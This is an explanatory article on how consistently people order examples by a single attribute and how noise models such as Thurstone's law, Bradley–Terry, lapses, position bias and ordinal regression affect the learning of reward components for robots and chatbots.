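# How Reliably People Order Examples by a Single Attribute, and What This Means for Reward Learning

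## Ordinal judgments and reward components

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from what they do or how they answer questions, so that nobody has to write the goal down in full. In a standard example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk, and a person wants to teach it to keep the cup away from the laptop. The robot needs a reward function, which is a rule that gives every situation a number, with higher numbers for situations the person prefers. The robot then looks for movements whose numbers add up to a high total.

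The obvious way to teach this is to guide the arm through the movement once. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, use the cup and the laptop as their running example and explain why one demonstration is rarely enough. The robot sees a curved path around the laptop. Perhaps the person cares about the laptop, but perhaps they just happened to keep the cup upright, or like curved paths in general. Many reward functions fit the same demonstration, and a robot that tries to learn everything at once needs a lot of varied data to rule out the wrong ones. Their proposal is to divide the work: first teach the robot what "close to the laptop" means, on its own, and only then how much it matters. The reward of a path becomes a weighted sum,

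$$R(\text{path}) = \sum_{s \in \text{path}} \left[ w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) \right]$$

where $s$ runs over the states the arm passes through. Each $\phi$ is a reward component, a learned function that scores one thing, such as closeness to the laptop or the tilt of the cup. Each weight $w$ sets how much that thing counts and in which direction. For closeness to a laptop the weight is negative.

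Roboticists still use this form. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, starts from the same sum. Components also give people something specific to answer questions about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person who seems indifferent to a feature really is, so its robot asks about that feature in words.

Some reward models for chatbots have a similar structure. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained one that gives every answer five scores: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) also scores five dimensions and takes their plain average, so an error of one point in one component shifts the reward by a fifth of a point.

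### An order without units

Training a component requires some information about how much of the attribute each example has. Bobu and colleagues considered asking people for numerical values but decided against it, because it would take too many labels and because people are "notoriously unreliable" at putting precise figures on their preferences. The second reason, as they state it, is about preferences, and wouldn't apply to a physical distance, which a person could measure with a tape measure. But no such instrument exists for harmfulness. It is hard to say what 6.3 units of harm would be, whereas the question "which of these two texts is more harmful?" makes sense.

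The judge is the person who answers, and an item is one example the judge looks at, which may be a text, an image, a robot state or a whole trajectory. The attribute is the single concept by which the judge orders the items. In an ordinal judgment, the judge says which item has more of the attribute, or which ordered category an item falls in, but not how many units apart the items are. A model fitted to many of these judgments gives each item a latent value, an amount of the attribute that nobody observes directly. A good reward component should be monotone in the attribute, so that an item with more of the attribute never gets a lower score.

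Here are five items, all invented. Each is a position of the cup, with distances to the nearest part of the laptop.

| State | Horizontal distance | Height above laptop | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 60 cm | 60 cm |
| B | 12 cm | 9 cm | 15 cm |
| C | 20 cm | 15 cm | 25 cm |
| D | 30 cm | 40 cm | 50 cm |
| E | 45 cm | 28 cm | 53 cm |

In state A the cup hangs right over the laptop. Suppose the attribute is horizontal closeness, since liquid falls downwards, and a judge correctly orders the states from closest to farthest as A, B, C, D, E. The scores 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 record that order, and so do 25, 16, 9, 4, 1. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) calls this an ordinal scale, on which any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good scale. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, equal differences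 in the numbers represent equal differences in the attribute, and only the unit and zero point can be changed, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Distance in centimetres is at least an interval scale. The step from B to C is 8 cm and the step from D to E is 15 cm, but the scores 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 make both steps equal to 1.

The difference matters because a reward function adds scores together. Suppose a robot wants the lower total closeness and can take a short path through A and D or another through B and C. If A, B, C and D score 5, 4, 3 and 2, the paths tie at 7. If the scores are squared, the totals are 29 and 25, so the robot avoids the path through A. If it uses their square roots instead, the totals are about 3.65 and 3.73, so it picks the path through A, which goes directly over the laptop. All three sets of scores agree with every comparison the judge could make between two of these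 states.

Stevens pointed out that an order-preserving change of scale always leaves the same item at the median but can change which item is at the mean. He did not want to ban averaging ordinal data, because he thought it often led to useful results, and he said the size of the error depends on how unequal the true intervals are. Order alone does not determine the spacing between items, so reward learning usually gets the spacing from an assumption about how judges err. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the chance of choosing one item over another depends on the gap between their latent values.

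### Ways of asking

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items and says which has more of the attribute, sometimes with "equal" as a third answer. In an ordered rating, the judge puts each item into one of several ordered categories, as on the five-point scales of HelpSteer2. In a full ranking, the judge puts a whole set in order. The evaluators in *AlignDiff* (2023), a project on simulated robots with adjustable movement, sorted three videos at a time from weakest to strongest. In a best–worst choice, the judge picks only the items with the most and the least of the attribute. In a feature trace, the judge produces a movement by hand along which the attribute steadily decreases, for example by starting directly above a laptop and moving outwards.

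These formats yield very different amounts of information per question. A full ranking of five items orders all ten pairs, as does a feature trace with five states. A best–worst choice among five items orders seven pairs, and a single comparison orders one. A single rating orders none, because the judge must rate two items and put them in different categories to order a pair.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

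When someone asks whether people can order examples reliably, they may have any of these questions in mind:

- Does a judge give the same answer to the same question on another day?
- Do one judge's answers fit a single order, or do some of them run in a circle?
- Do different judges agree?
- Do the answers measure the attribute that the question was meant to measure?

A judge comparing the five cup positions could sensibly take "Which cup is closer to the laptop?" to mean straight-line distance when the designer meant horizontal distance. The judge compares all ten pairs twice, a week apart, and gives the same answers both times. The answers fit a single order, from closest to farthest: B, C, D, E, A. A colleague who reads the question the same way will agree on every pair. The data fully meet the first three standards, but a robot that learns from them will treat a cup held high over the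 keyboard as the safest of the five states.

Kendall's tau puts a number on the mismatch. Take two orders of the same items and go through the pairs. A pair is concordant if both orders put the same item first, and discordant if they put different items first. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ items, and no ties, Weisstein, in *Kendall Tau*, gives the coefficient as

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

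Kendall's tau runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for an exact reversal. The judge orders all ten pairs the same way in both sessions, so tau between the sessions is 1. The judge's order agrees with the intended one on the six pairs among B, C, D and E and disagrees on the four pairs that involve A, so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. With five items, that is barely better than a random order, since 49 of the 120 possible orders match the intended one at least this well.

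Tau suits ordinal data because it uses only the direction of each pair, so any strictly increasing renumbering leaves it unchanged (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Kendall tau metric*). However, it treats all pairs as equally important. The order A, D, E, B, C also has a tau of 0.2 with the intended order, yet it keeps the one state that threatens the keyboard in its correct place. Tau can also mislead on feature traces, because neighbouring states on a path resemble each other. Weisstein cites a 2026 proof by Xie and Zhu that tau between two unrelated random walks does not shrink towards zero as the walks get longer. Its variance stays near 0.108, so values around 0.3 or −0.3 are ordinary. A moderate tau between an attribute and a learned score along one long movement may therefore be very weak evidence that the two are related.

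Judges can also differ in how they interpret the wording of a criterion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive" or "actionable". Such a judge can give very similar answers when asked again, so consistency checks will not reveal the different interpretation. The paper recommends other tools, including interviews about how judges read the criterion and statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups.

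Judgments of physical attributes are easy to check against measurements. In AlignDiff, crowd workers compared videos of a walking robot, and their answers matched the simulator's measurements about 86% of the time for speed and 84% for torso height. Excluding "equal" answers raises these figures to 97% and 98%, so most of the errors came from workers who saw no difference where the simulator recorded one. "Humanness", the degree to which the robot moves like a person, can't be checked this way. Three judges who compared the same 100 pairs also agreed least often on humanness, 72% of the time, compared with 84% for speed.

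Disagreement between judges does not show that any of them answers at random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts on eight separate factors. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. Yet in interviews each psychiatrist described a coherent approach, centred on safety, the patient's engagement or cultural context. Interviews are weaker evidence of consistency than repeated ratings would be, but the steady differences between the psychiatrists' ratings (up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale) also suggest that each was consistent.

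Sometimes the intended attribute depends on the person judging it. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ask people in which of two states the robot better "respects" a feature such as laptop distance. In their example, an empty mug respects it better than a full one held dangerously close. Twelve participants taught a robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. Six described broadly the same relation, and the other six described five different variants. Measuring distance would be the wrong way to check these judgments, because the method is supposed to learn each person's own interpretation of the feature.

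### Why overall preference is a poor guide

Most research on human feedback measures which answer people prefer overall. Its consistency figures may not apply to judgments of a single attribute, because an overall preference combines several. The annotators of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) wrote down reasons for their choices, and a keyword count linked 49.4% of these reasons to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to verbosity. A judge may reverse an overall preference because they weigh the attributes differently, even if they see each attribute as before. So people could be consistent on each attribute even when their overall preferences are inconsistent.

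Judges sometimes agree more on a narrower attribute than on a broad one, and sometimes less. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, they agreed on 86% of comparisons for harmlessness and 70% for the broader notion of helpfulness. HelpSteer2 found less agreement on several narrow attributes than on helpfulness. After improvements to the procedure, weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.71 for helpfulness, 0.54 for verbosity, 0.42 for complexity and 0.39 for coherence. Part of the gap between helpfulness and coherence may be an artefact, because nearly all the answers were coherent and kappa tends to be low when scores hardly vary. The final round of filtering widened the gap further by removing answers on which judges disagreed about helpfulness. However, the attributes already ranked in this order in the first batch of data, before the filtering and the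 other improvements.

Correctness did as well as helpfulness, at 0.72. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.94 in the finished dataset, so a component trained on the correctness ratings would nearly duplicate the helpfulness component.

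## What reward learning assumes about judges

A feature trace yields a lot of training data because Bobu and colleagues pair every state in it with every later one. A trace of 31 states, their average length, makes 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces make 4,650. A neural network $\phi$ then learns to score the earlier state in each pair higher, using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

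Here $s \succ s'$ means that state $s$ has more of the attribute than $s'$. Training makes the recorded orders as likely as possible.

This only orders states within a trace. To put all the traces on the same scale, another term pushes their starting states towards one score and their final states towards another. The person must therefore start every trace where the attribute is strongest and end it where the attribute is weakest, without letting it increase along the way. That is easy enough when the attribute is distance from a laptop. For harder attributes, the person can say at what percentage of the range a trace starts or ends, but this requires some of the numerical judgment that traces were supposed to avoid.

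The method allows for mistakes. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, uses the Bradley–Terry model because people don't keep perfectly to the order. But the training treats each pair as separate evidence, even though all the pairs in a trace come from one movement. Someone who misjudges the laptop's position and moves towards it for the first ten states reverses at least 45 pairs at once.

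Methods that use comparisons also assume an order. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person has a weak order for every value. This means that they can compare any two items, may call them equal, and never rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The paper also assumes that people broadly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. The different rules that people taught a robot for sharp utensils are a reason to check this second assumption before relying on it.

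Even a perfect order does not show how far apart the items are. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses training labels that include the size of the difference. The learned components reproduced at least 98% of the intended preferences, but the labels were simulated, so it remains open whether people could supply them. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better on each of ten concepts, such as coherence and honesty. A language model, GPT-4o, made these judgments.

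Bobu and colleagues tested twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, who dragged a simulated arm with a mouse and gave ten traces for each of three features. The resulting components were far closer to the true geometric features than untrained networks were. Their errors did not differ significantly from those of components taught by experts (p = 0.096), but with twelve people that is weak evidence of equal quality. The study measured the trained network's error rather than how often the traces broke the intended order, so its results don't separate the person's mistakes from the network's.

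When the robot was missing only one feature, having a novice teach it still led to a better reward than learning directly from demonstrations. The advantage was no longer reliable when novices taught all three features, although the competing method benefited from expert demonstrations on a real arm.

In the utensil study, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues asked participants for 100 comparisons per feature and allowed "equal" as an answer. They then rated how well the learned component matched their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rose from 12.3 with no comparisons to 22.3 with 50, but only to 22.7 with all 100. Participants were fairly satisfied with what they had taught, but their ratings don't measure whether they would answer the same questions the same way twice.

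## Noise in a single comparison

People who compare the same two items twice sometimes give opposite answers. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of comparison on this fact in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In one of his examples, judging handwriting, the same sample looks slightly better on some occasions than on others, so when two samples are nearly equal, the weaker one will sometimes look better.

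### Thurstone's law

Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the latent values of two items. In each comparison, the judge's impression of an item equals its latent value plus a random error. The two errors are normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $r$. The judge chooses item 1 if the impression of item 1 exceeds that of item 2.

This difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is $S_1 - S_2$ and its variance is $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2$, so

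$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Thurstone wrote the law the other way round, because an experimenter knows the proportion of answers and wants to find the gap:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the value of $z$ at which $\Phi(z)$ equals the observed proportion.

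Suppose the gap is 1 and both standard deviations are 1. If the judge's impressions of the two items are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.41, and the judge picks the right item with probability Φ(0.71), or 76%. If the impressions correlate at 0.5, that standard deviation falls to 1 and accuracy rises to 84%. Impressions can correlate positively because a judge in a generous mood sees both samples as better than usual, and this shared error cancels out in the comparison. Contrast can make the correlation negative, since a very good sample can make its neighbour look worse. At a correlation of −0.5, accuracy is 72%. Thurstone expected contrast to be weak for complex items such as handwriting and set the correlation to zero, although he admitted that experiments had not yet confirmed this.

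The full law has too many unknowns to be usable. If every pair has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than observed proportions. Even with one correlation for all pairs, $n$ items leave $2n - 1$ unknowns against $n(n-1)/2$ proportions, so the experimenter needs at least five items. In the simplest version, Thurstone's Case V, all items have the same standard deviation and the errors are independent. With that standard deviation as the unit,

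$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,x_{12}$$

and an observed proportion of 76% gives back the gap of 1. Thurstone thought this version would do for "rather coarse scaling".

Thurstone's proportions come from one judge who answers the same question many times. Reward learning more commonly uses many judges who answer once each. Thurstone extended his law of comparative judgment to groups by assuming that impressions also follow a normal distribution across people, but he warned that this assumption can fail when prejudices about particular features divide the group. A 60% majority could come from judges who are all unsure, or from a group in which 60% would always choose one example and 40% would always choose the other.

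### The Bradley–Terry model

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to derive the Bradley–Terry model. One keeps Thurstone's account of impressions and changes only the error distribution, from normal to Gumbel. The average of many random quantities tends towards a normal distribution, while their maximum often tends towards a Gumbel. So Thurstone's law suits a judge whose impression averages many small sensations, and the Bradley–Terry model suits one whose impression depends on the strongest of them.

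Suppose the impressions are independent, and the chance that the impression of item $i$ falls below $x$ is $F_i(x) = \exp(-e^{S_i - x})$. The judge chooses $i$ over $j$ when the impression of $j$ is the lower one. To get the total probability, multiply the density of each possible impression of $i$ by the chance that the impression of $j$ falls below it, and add up the results:

$$P(i \succ j) = \int F_j(x)\,F_i'(x)\,dx = \int e^{S_i - x}\exp\left[-(e^{S_i} + e^{S_j})e^{-x}\right]dx = \frac{e^{S_i}}{e^{S_i} + e^{S_j}}$$

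Dividing top and bottom by $e^{S_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_i - S_j)}}$$

which is a logistic function of the gap. Bobu and colleagues use the same formula to train on feature traces. There is also a shortcut, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) takes: assume from the start that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. That paper puts the popularity of the logistic version down to convenience and a better fit to data. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually give very similar results, so convenience is probably the better reason.

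The formula uses only the gap between latent values, so adding 10 to every value changes no probability, and the zero point is arbitrary. The unit depends on the noise. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated judges, shows this by multiplying the gap by a constant, β. At β = 0 the simulated judge answers at random, and its errors disappear as β grows. Doubling β and halving every gap leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether the judge is careful and the items are similar, or the judge is careless and the items are very different. If a designer trains one reward component on closeness and another on harmfulness, a gap of 1 means something different in each, and the designer has to choose weights that correct for this.

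A perfect judge is therefore a problem for the model. Suppose someone compares the five cup positions many times and never makes a mistake. Widening the gaps between the latent values always makes these answers more likely under the model, so no finite set of values fits best. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that prevents this. However one divides the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has won at least once against an item in the other. The model gets its spacing from the judge's mistakes, so without any, the spacing of a trained component depends on other things, such as when the training stops.

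### Just-noticeable differences

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical quantities, have measured such mistakes since the nineteenth century. A just-noticeable difference, or discrimination threshold, is the difference that people detect at a chosen success rate, often 75% or 84%. Under Weber's law, this difference is a constant fraction of the quantity being judged. For example, if the just-noticeable difference is 1 cm at 10 cm, it should be 2 cm at 20 cm.

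van Beek, Bergmann Tiest and Kappers (2014), in *Haptic Discrimination of Distance*, tested this with distances that people felt through arm movements. Twelve blindfolded participants moved the handle of a machine along a virtual tunnel, then along a second one of a different length, and said which movement was longer. They couldn't answer "equal", and they learned after each trial whether they were right. The two movements started from different places, so that participants had to judge distance and couldn't rely on where their hand ended up. Each participant compared a reference distance with eight others, ten times each.

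Participants detected a difference of 2.1 cm from a 15 cm reference 84% of the time. The same threshold was 2.8 cm for a 25 cm reference and 3.8 cm for 35 cm. These thresholds are 14.3%, 11.2% and 10.8% of the reference distances. Weber's law holds fairly well for the two longer distances, but the percentage at 15 cm was significantly higher. When the machine moved the participant's arm, the threshold at 25 cm rose from 2.8 to 3.8 cm.

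People make more errors when the two distances are closer together. The 2.8 cm threshold implies that they answer correctly about 92% of the time when the distances differ by 4 cm, and 64% of the time when they differ by 1 cm. These people were judging one simple attribute, with feedback, and still made many mistakes. Someone who guides a robot arm by hand can also watch it, so they would probably do better.

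Results for duration are similar. Twenty people in *Percept of the duration of a vibrotactile stimulus is altered* compared how long vibrations lasted, and their thresholds rose from 72.8 milliseconds for a half-second vibration to 193.8 milliseconds for a 1.5-second one. On average, the threshold was 13.1% of the vibration's duration. Changing the strength of a vibration also altered how long it seemed to last. This error shifts answers in one direction, so averaging repeated answers won't remove it.

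Weber's law affects the spacing of the values a reward component learns. If errors depend on the ratio between two distances, and the model assumes equal noise everywhere, it must assign equal gaps to equal ratios. The latent values then follow the logarithm of distance, so the step from 10 to 20 cm counts as much as the step from 20 to 40 cm. As Thurstone explains in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Weber's law is about which differences people can detect, and it coincides with a logarithmic scale of sensation only if all items have equal noise. A component with logarithmic spacing is still monotone, but it makes each centimetre near the laptop count for more. That may well be what the user wants, but the spacing reflects how finely people perceive distance rather than how much they care about it.

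Harmfulness has no physical scale, so nobody can test Weber's law on it. Thurstone's law doesn't require a physical scale, so Thurstone could apply it to handwriting.

Accuracy declines gradually as the difference between two items shrinks, so answers below the just-noticeable difference still carry some information, as the 64% for a 1 cm difference shows. Many people instead think of the threshold as a hard limit below which they can only guess. In *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, nearly all participants said they would be completely guessing if they had to tell 100 pounds from 101. Judges who believe this may answer "equal" too readily when they have the option.

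### Lapses and uneven noise

In both models, errors become vanishingly rare when the gap is large. Real judges also press the wrong key or stop paying attention. Psychologists call these errors lapses. If a judge answers at random with probability λ, whatever the items are, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_i - S_j)}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

*Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes the effect of lapses as a vertical compression of the curve. Accuracy can't rise above 1 − λ/2, where λ is the lapse rate, because half of the random answers are right by luck. With a lapse rate of 5%, accuracy levels off at 97.5% (*Psychophysical measurements in children*).

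*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) sets the lapse rate λ at 0.1 for people comparing short clips of simulated behaviour. They judged overall preference, not a single attribute, and the paper does not explain the figure. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes the missing explanation and estimates the rate from human data instead. *B-Pref* reverses a share ε of the simulated answers, which is equivalent to a lapse rate of 2ε because a random answer is wrong only half the time.

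The table shows how often a judge picks the right item under each model. The gaps are in Thurstone's units, and the Bradley–Terry scale is set to match Thurstone's law at a gap of 1.

| Gap | Thurstone, equal noise | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry, 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 91.0% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 94.1% |

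The first two models differ by about one percentage point at most, but lapses make a large difference at wide gaps. If a judge follows Thurstone's law with 10% lapses, an analyst who ignores the lapses will estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.88 and a true gap of 4 as only 2.3. The estimates keep the examples in the right order but place the extremes much closer to the middle.

Lapses are hard to measure because a wrong answer looks the same whatever caused it. One method is to include catch trials, questions so easy that only an inattentive judge should fail them. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however large the gap became, because errors on even the easiest questions can have other causes, such as poor sensitivity. Each judge also needs to answer many catch trials. In *Psychophysics with children*, most participants made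 no errors on 16 of them, and a single error implied a lapse rate of 12.5%. But someone with a 10% lapse rate has a 44% chance of getting all 16 right. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 60 easy questions without a mistake.

Noise can also differ from item to item. Judges may be consistent about a plain threat but waver over a sarcastic joke. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three samples, here called F, G and H, where judges' impressions vary least for F and most for H. Suppose the standard deviations are 1, 1.5 and 2.25, G is 1 unit better than F, and H is 1.5 units better than G. Judges then prefer G to F and H to G equally often, 71% of the time. A model that assumes equal noise will estimate the two gaps as equal, although the second is 50% larger.

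The mistake is hard to detect by comparing F with H directly. The true rate is about 84.5% and the equal-noise model predicts 86.6%, so telling these rates apart would take more than a thousand comparisons of the pair. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* develops a way to estimate each item's noise and a criterion for when the simpler model is good enough.

### Ties and position bias

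Thurstone's judges had to choose an item even when the two seemed equal. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) adds a zone of indecision. Let $D$ be the impression of the second item minus the impression of the first. The judge answers "first" if $D$ is below a boundary $\delta_1$, answers "second" if $D$ is above a boundary $\delta_2$, and is undecided if $D$ is between them.

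If two equal items each have a standard deviation of 1 and the boundaries are at −1 and 1, the judge will be undecided 52% of the time and will choose each item 24% of the time. If the "undecided" option is removed and the judge guesses "first" in three out of four undecided cases, the first item wins 63% of the comparisons. Under Thurstone's equal-noise law, that win rate implies a gap of 0.47, although the true gap is zero.

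A judge can also have a position bias without guessing, if the boundaries aren't centred on zero. With boundaries at −2 and 1, the judge chooses the first of two equal items 8% of the time and the second 24% of the time. When judges are forced to choose, very different combinations of these two kinds of bias fit the data almost equally well. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 sets of answers and recovered the true values more accurately when the simulated judges could report indecision. They also refitted published data from human observers and confirmed that forced answers could not settle some of the hypotheses.

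Many researchers show each pair in both orders and pool the answers. That removes the false winner between equal items, but it makes real gaps look smaller. Suppose a judge's position bias is worth 1 unit and the true gap is also 1. The better item wins 92% of the time in the favoured position and 50% in the other. The average is 71%, compared with 76% for an unbiased judge. Fitting the bias as a separate term avoids this:

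$$P(\text{first} \succ \text{second}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{first}} - S_{\text{second}} + b)}}$$

where $b$ is positive for a judge who favours the first position.

An "equal" option introduces its own problem, because judges differ in how small a difference must be before they call two items equal. An "equal" answer can also hide a real difference, as it often did in AlignDiff. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* treats such an answer as half a vote for each item. This is better than a biased guess, but it discards information about the size of the gap.

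### When judges miss the difference

In all these models, a near-even split is mainly a sign that two items are close. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers another explanation, that the gap may be large but hard to notice. For example, a polite and fluent medical answer might recommend one lethal dose, and a judge who skims it will see little difference in harmfulness between it and a safe answer.

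In Xing's model, the probability that the judge chooses item 1 is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta + \beta\Delta)}}$$

Here Δ is the gap the judge would see after taking in all the information relevant to the intended criterion. The nonnegative multiplier β represents attention to that information, and η is a default tendency, such as choosing the first item or the longer one. The important change from *B-Pref* is that β and η can vary between questions. If β is the same everywhere and η is zero, the model is Bradley–Terry in different units.

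When β is zero, Δ drops out of the formula and the answer depends only on η. If η is also zero, each item is equally likely to be chosen, however large the gap is. Xing proves that no method can then identify the better item with a worst-case error below one half, even with unlimited answers. If η isn't zero, the data can be misleading as well as useless. With η = 0.85, about 70% of the answers favour the same item, and fitting a standard model will produce a clear gap.

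With some attention, judges can settle the order, but the number of answers they must give rises steeply as attention falls. Suppose the gap is either δ or −δ, there is no default tendency, and the answers are independent. Xing measures how much one answer helps to tell the two cases apart with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at most $(\beta\delta)^2/2$ per answer and adds up over answers. To keep the chance of error at or below α in both cases, the total must reach at least $2(1-2\alpha)^2$. So the number of answers $n$ must satisfy

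$$n \geq \frac{4(1 - 2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

An error rate of 5% requires at least 4 answers when βδ is 1, 324 when it is 0.1, and 32,400 when it is 0.01. A simple majority vote needs more than these minimums, about 1,080 answers when βδ is 0.1. Halving attention quadruples the minimum, so a designer with a fixed budget may do better to pay for fewer, slower judgments.

Uneven attention can even reverse the learned order. In one of Xing's examples, retold here with harmfulness as the attribute, text X is the most harmful, but its harm is hard to spot. Text Y is less harmful but openly nasty, and text Z is harmless. Judges call X more harmful than Y 60% of the time, X more harmful than Z 60% of the time, and Y more harmful than Z 88% of the time, so the majority is correct for every pair. With 100 comparisons per pair, X wins 120 times, Y 128 and Z 52. When all pairs have equally many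 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by total wins, so it puts Y above X.

The bound and the reversal are mathematical results and involve no human judges. Xing uses human data in two places, one of which is an analysis of 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The votes deviate from a single order slightly more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). But the votes are overall preferences, pooled over many people and questions, and Xing notes that pooling alone could produce the pattern.

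The other data set, from *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, involves a single attribute. People saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 participants. Everyone was more accurate when the bars differed more in their distance from the target, but the steepness of this relationship, β, varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70. For a difference of one step on the experiment's scale, that implies about 61% accuracy for the least sensitive participant and 94% for the most sensitive. Xing's β reflects eyesight and effort as well as attention, so this variation supports the idea that β differs between people but doesn't show that attention is the cause.

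Participants also took longer over harder questions, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally far from the target and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. That is still very little per answer, but annotation platforms often record response times already.

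## Sorting examples into ordered categories

A judge who rates texts for harmfulness from 1 to 5, one at a time, compares each text with their own idea of where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, rather than with other texts. Researchers often model such ratings with ordinal regression, which Peter McCullagh set out in *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (1980). This method keeps Thurstone's idea of a noisy impression and adds boundaries between the categories.

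### From impression to rating

Let $\theta$ be the latent value of a text. The judge's impression is $\theta$ plus a random error, and four thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3 < \tau_4$, divide the range of possible impressions into five categories. The judge gives a rating of $k$ or lower if the impression falls below $\tau_k$. If the error follows a logistic distribution,

$$P(\text{rating} \leq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau_k - \theta)}}$$

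This is the cumulative logit model, named for the logarithm of the odds of a rating of $k$ or lower, which equals $\tau_k - \theta$. The chance of a rating of exactly $k$ is the chance of $k$ or lower minus the chance of $k-1$ or lower.

Suppose a text has a latent value of 0.5 and the judge's thresholds are −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2. The chance of a 3 or lower is 55% and the chance of a 2 or lower is 23%, so the judge gives a 3 about 32% of the time. The table also includes a second judge, whose thresholds are all 1 higher.

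| Judge's thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −0.7, 0.7, 2 | 7.6% | 15.6% | 31.8% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 3.33 |
| −1, 0.3, 1.7, 3 | 18.2% | 26.8% | 31.8% | 15.6% | 7.6% | 2.67 |

Both judges are most likely to answer 3, but the chance of a 4 or 5 is 45% for the first and 23% for the second. Raising every threshold by 1 has the same effect as lowering the latent value by 1, so a single low rating may come from a milder text or from a judge who is less inclined to call texts harmful.

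This becomes a problem when different judges rate different texts. Suppose another text has a latent value of 1.5. If the first judge rates both, the more harmful text gets the higher rating 53% of the time and the lower rating 23% of the time. If the second judge rates the more harmful text and the first judge rates the other, each text is equally likely to get the higher rating.

### How many levels people can keep apart

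A scale with 50 categories records finer differences than a scale with five only if judges can tell the extra categories apart. Psychologists test this with absolute identification. In one version, a participant learns a label for each of several tones that differ only in pitch, then hears one tone at a time and gives its label. George Miller reviewed such experiments in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Listeners rarely confused the tones when there were four, but often did when there were five or more.

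Miller expressed performance in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of levels a person could name without error. Listeners reached about 2.5 bits for pitch, or about six tones, and 2.3 bits for loudness, or about five levels. For saltiness, people reached 1.9 bits, or fewer than four levels. They did better at judging the position of a pointer on a line, reaching 3.25 bits, or nearly ten positions.

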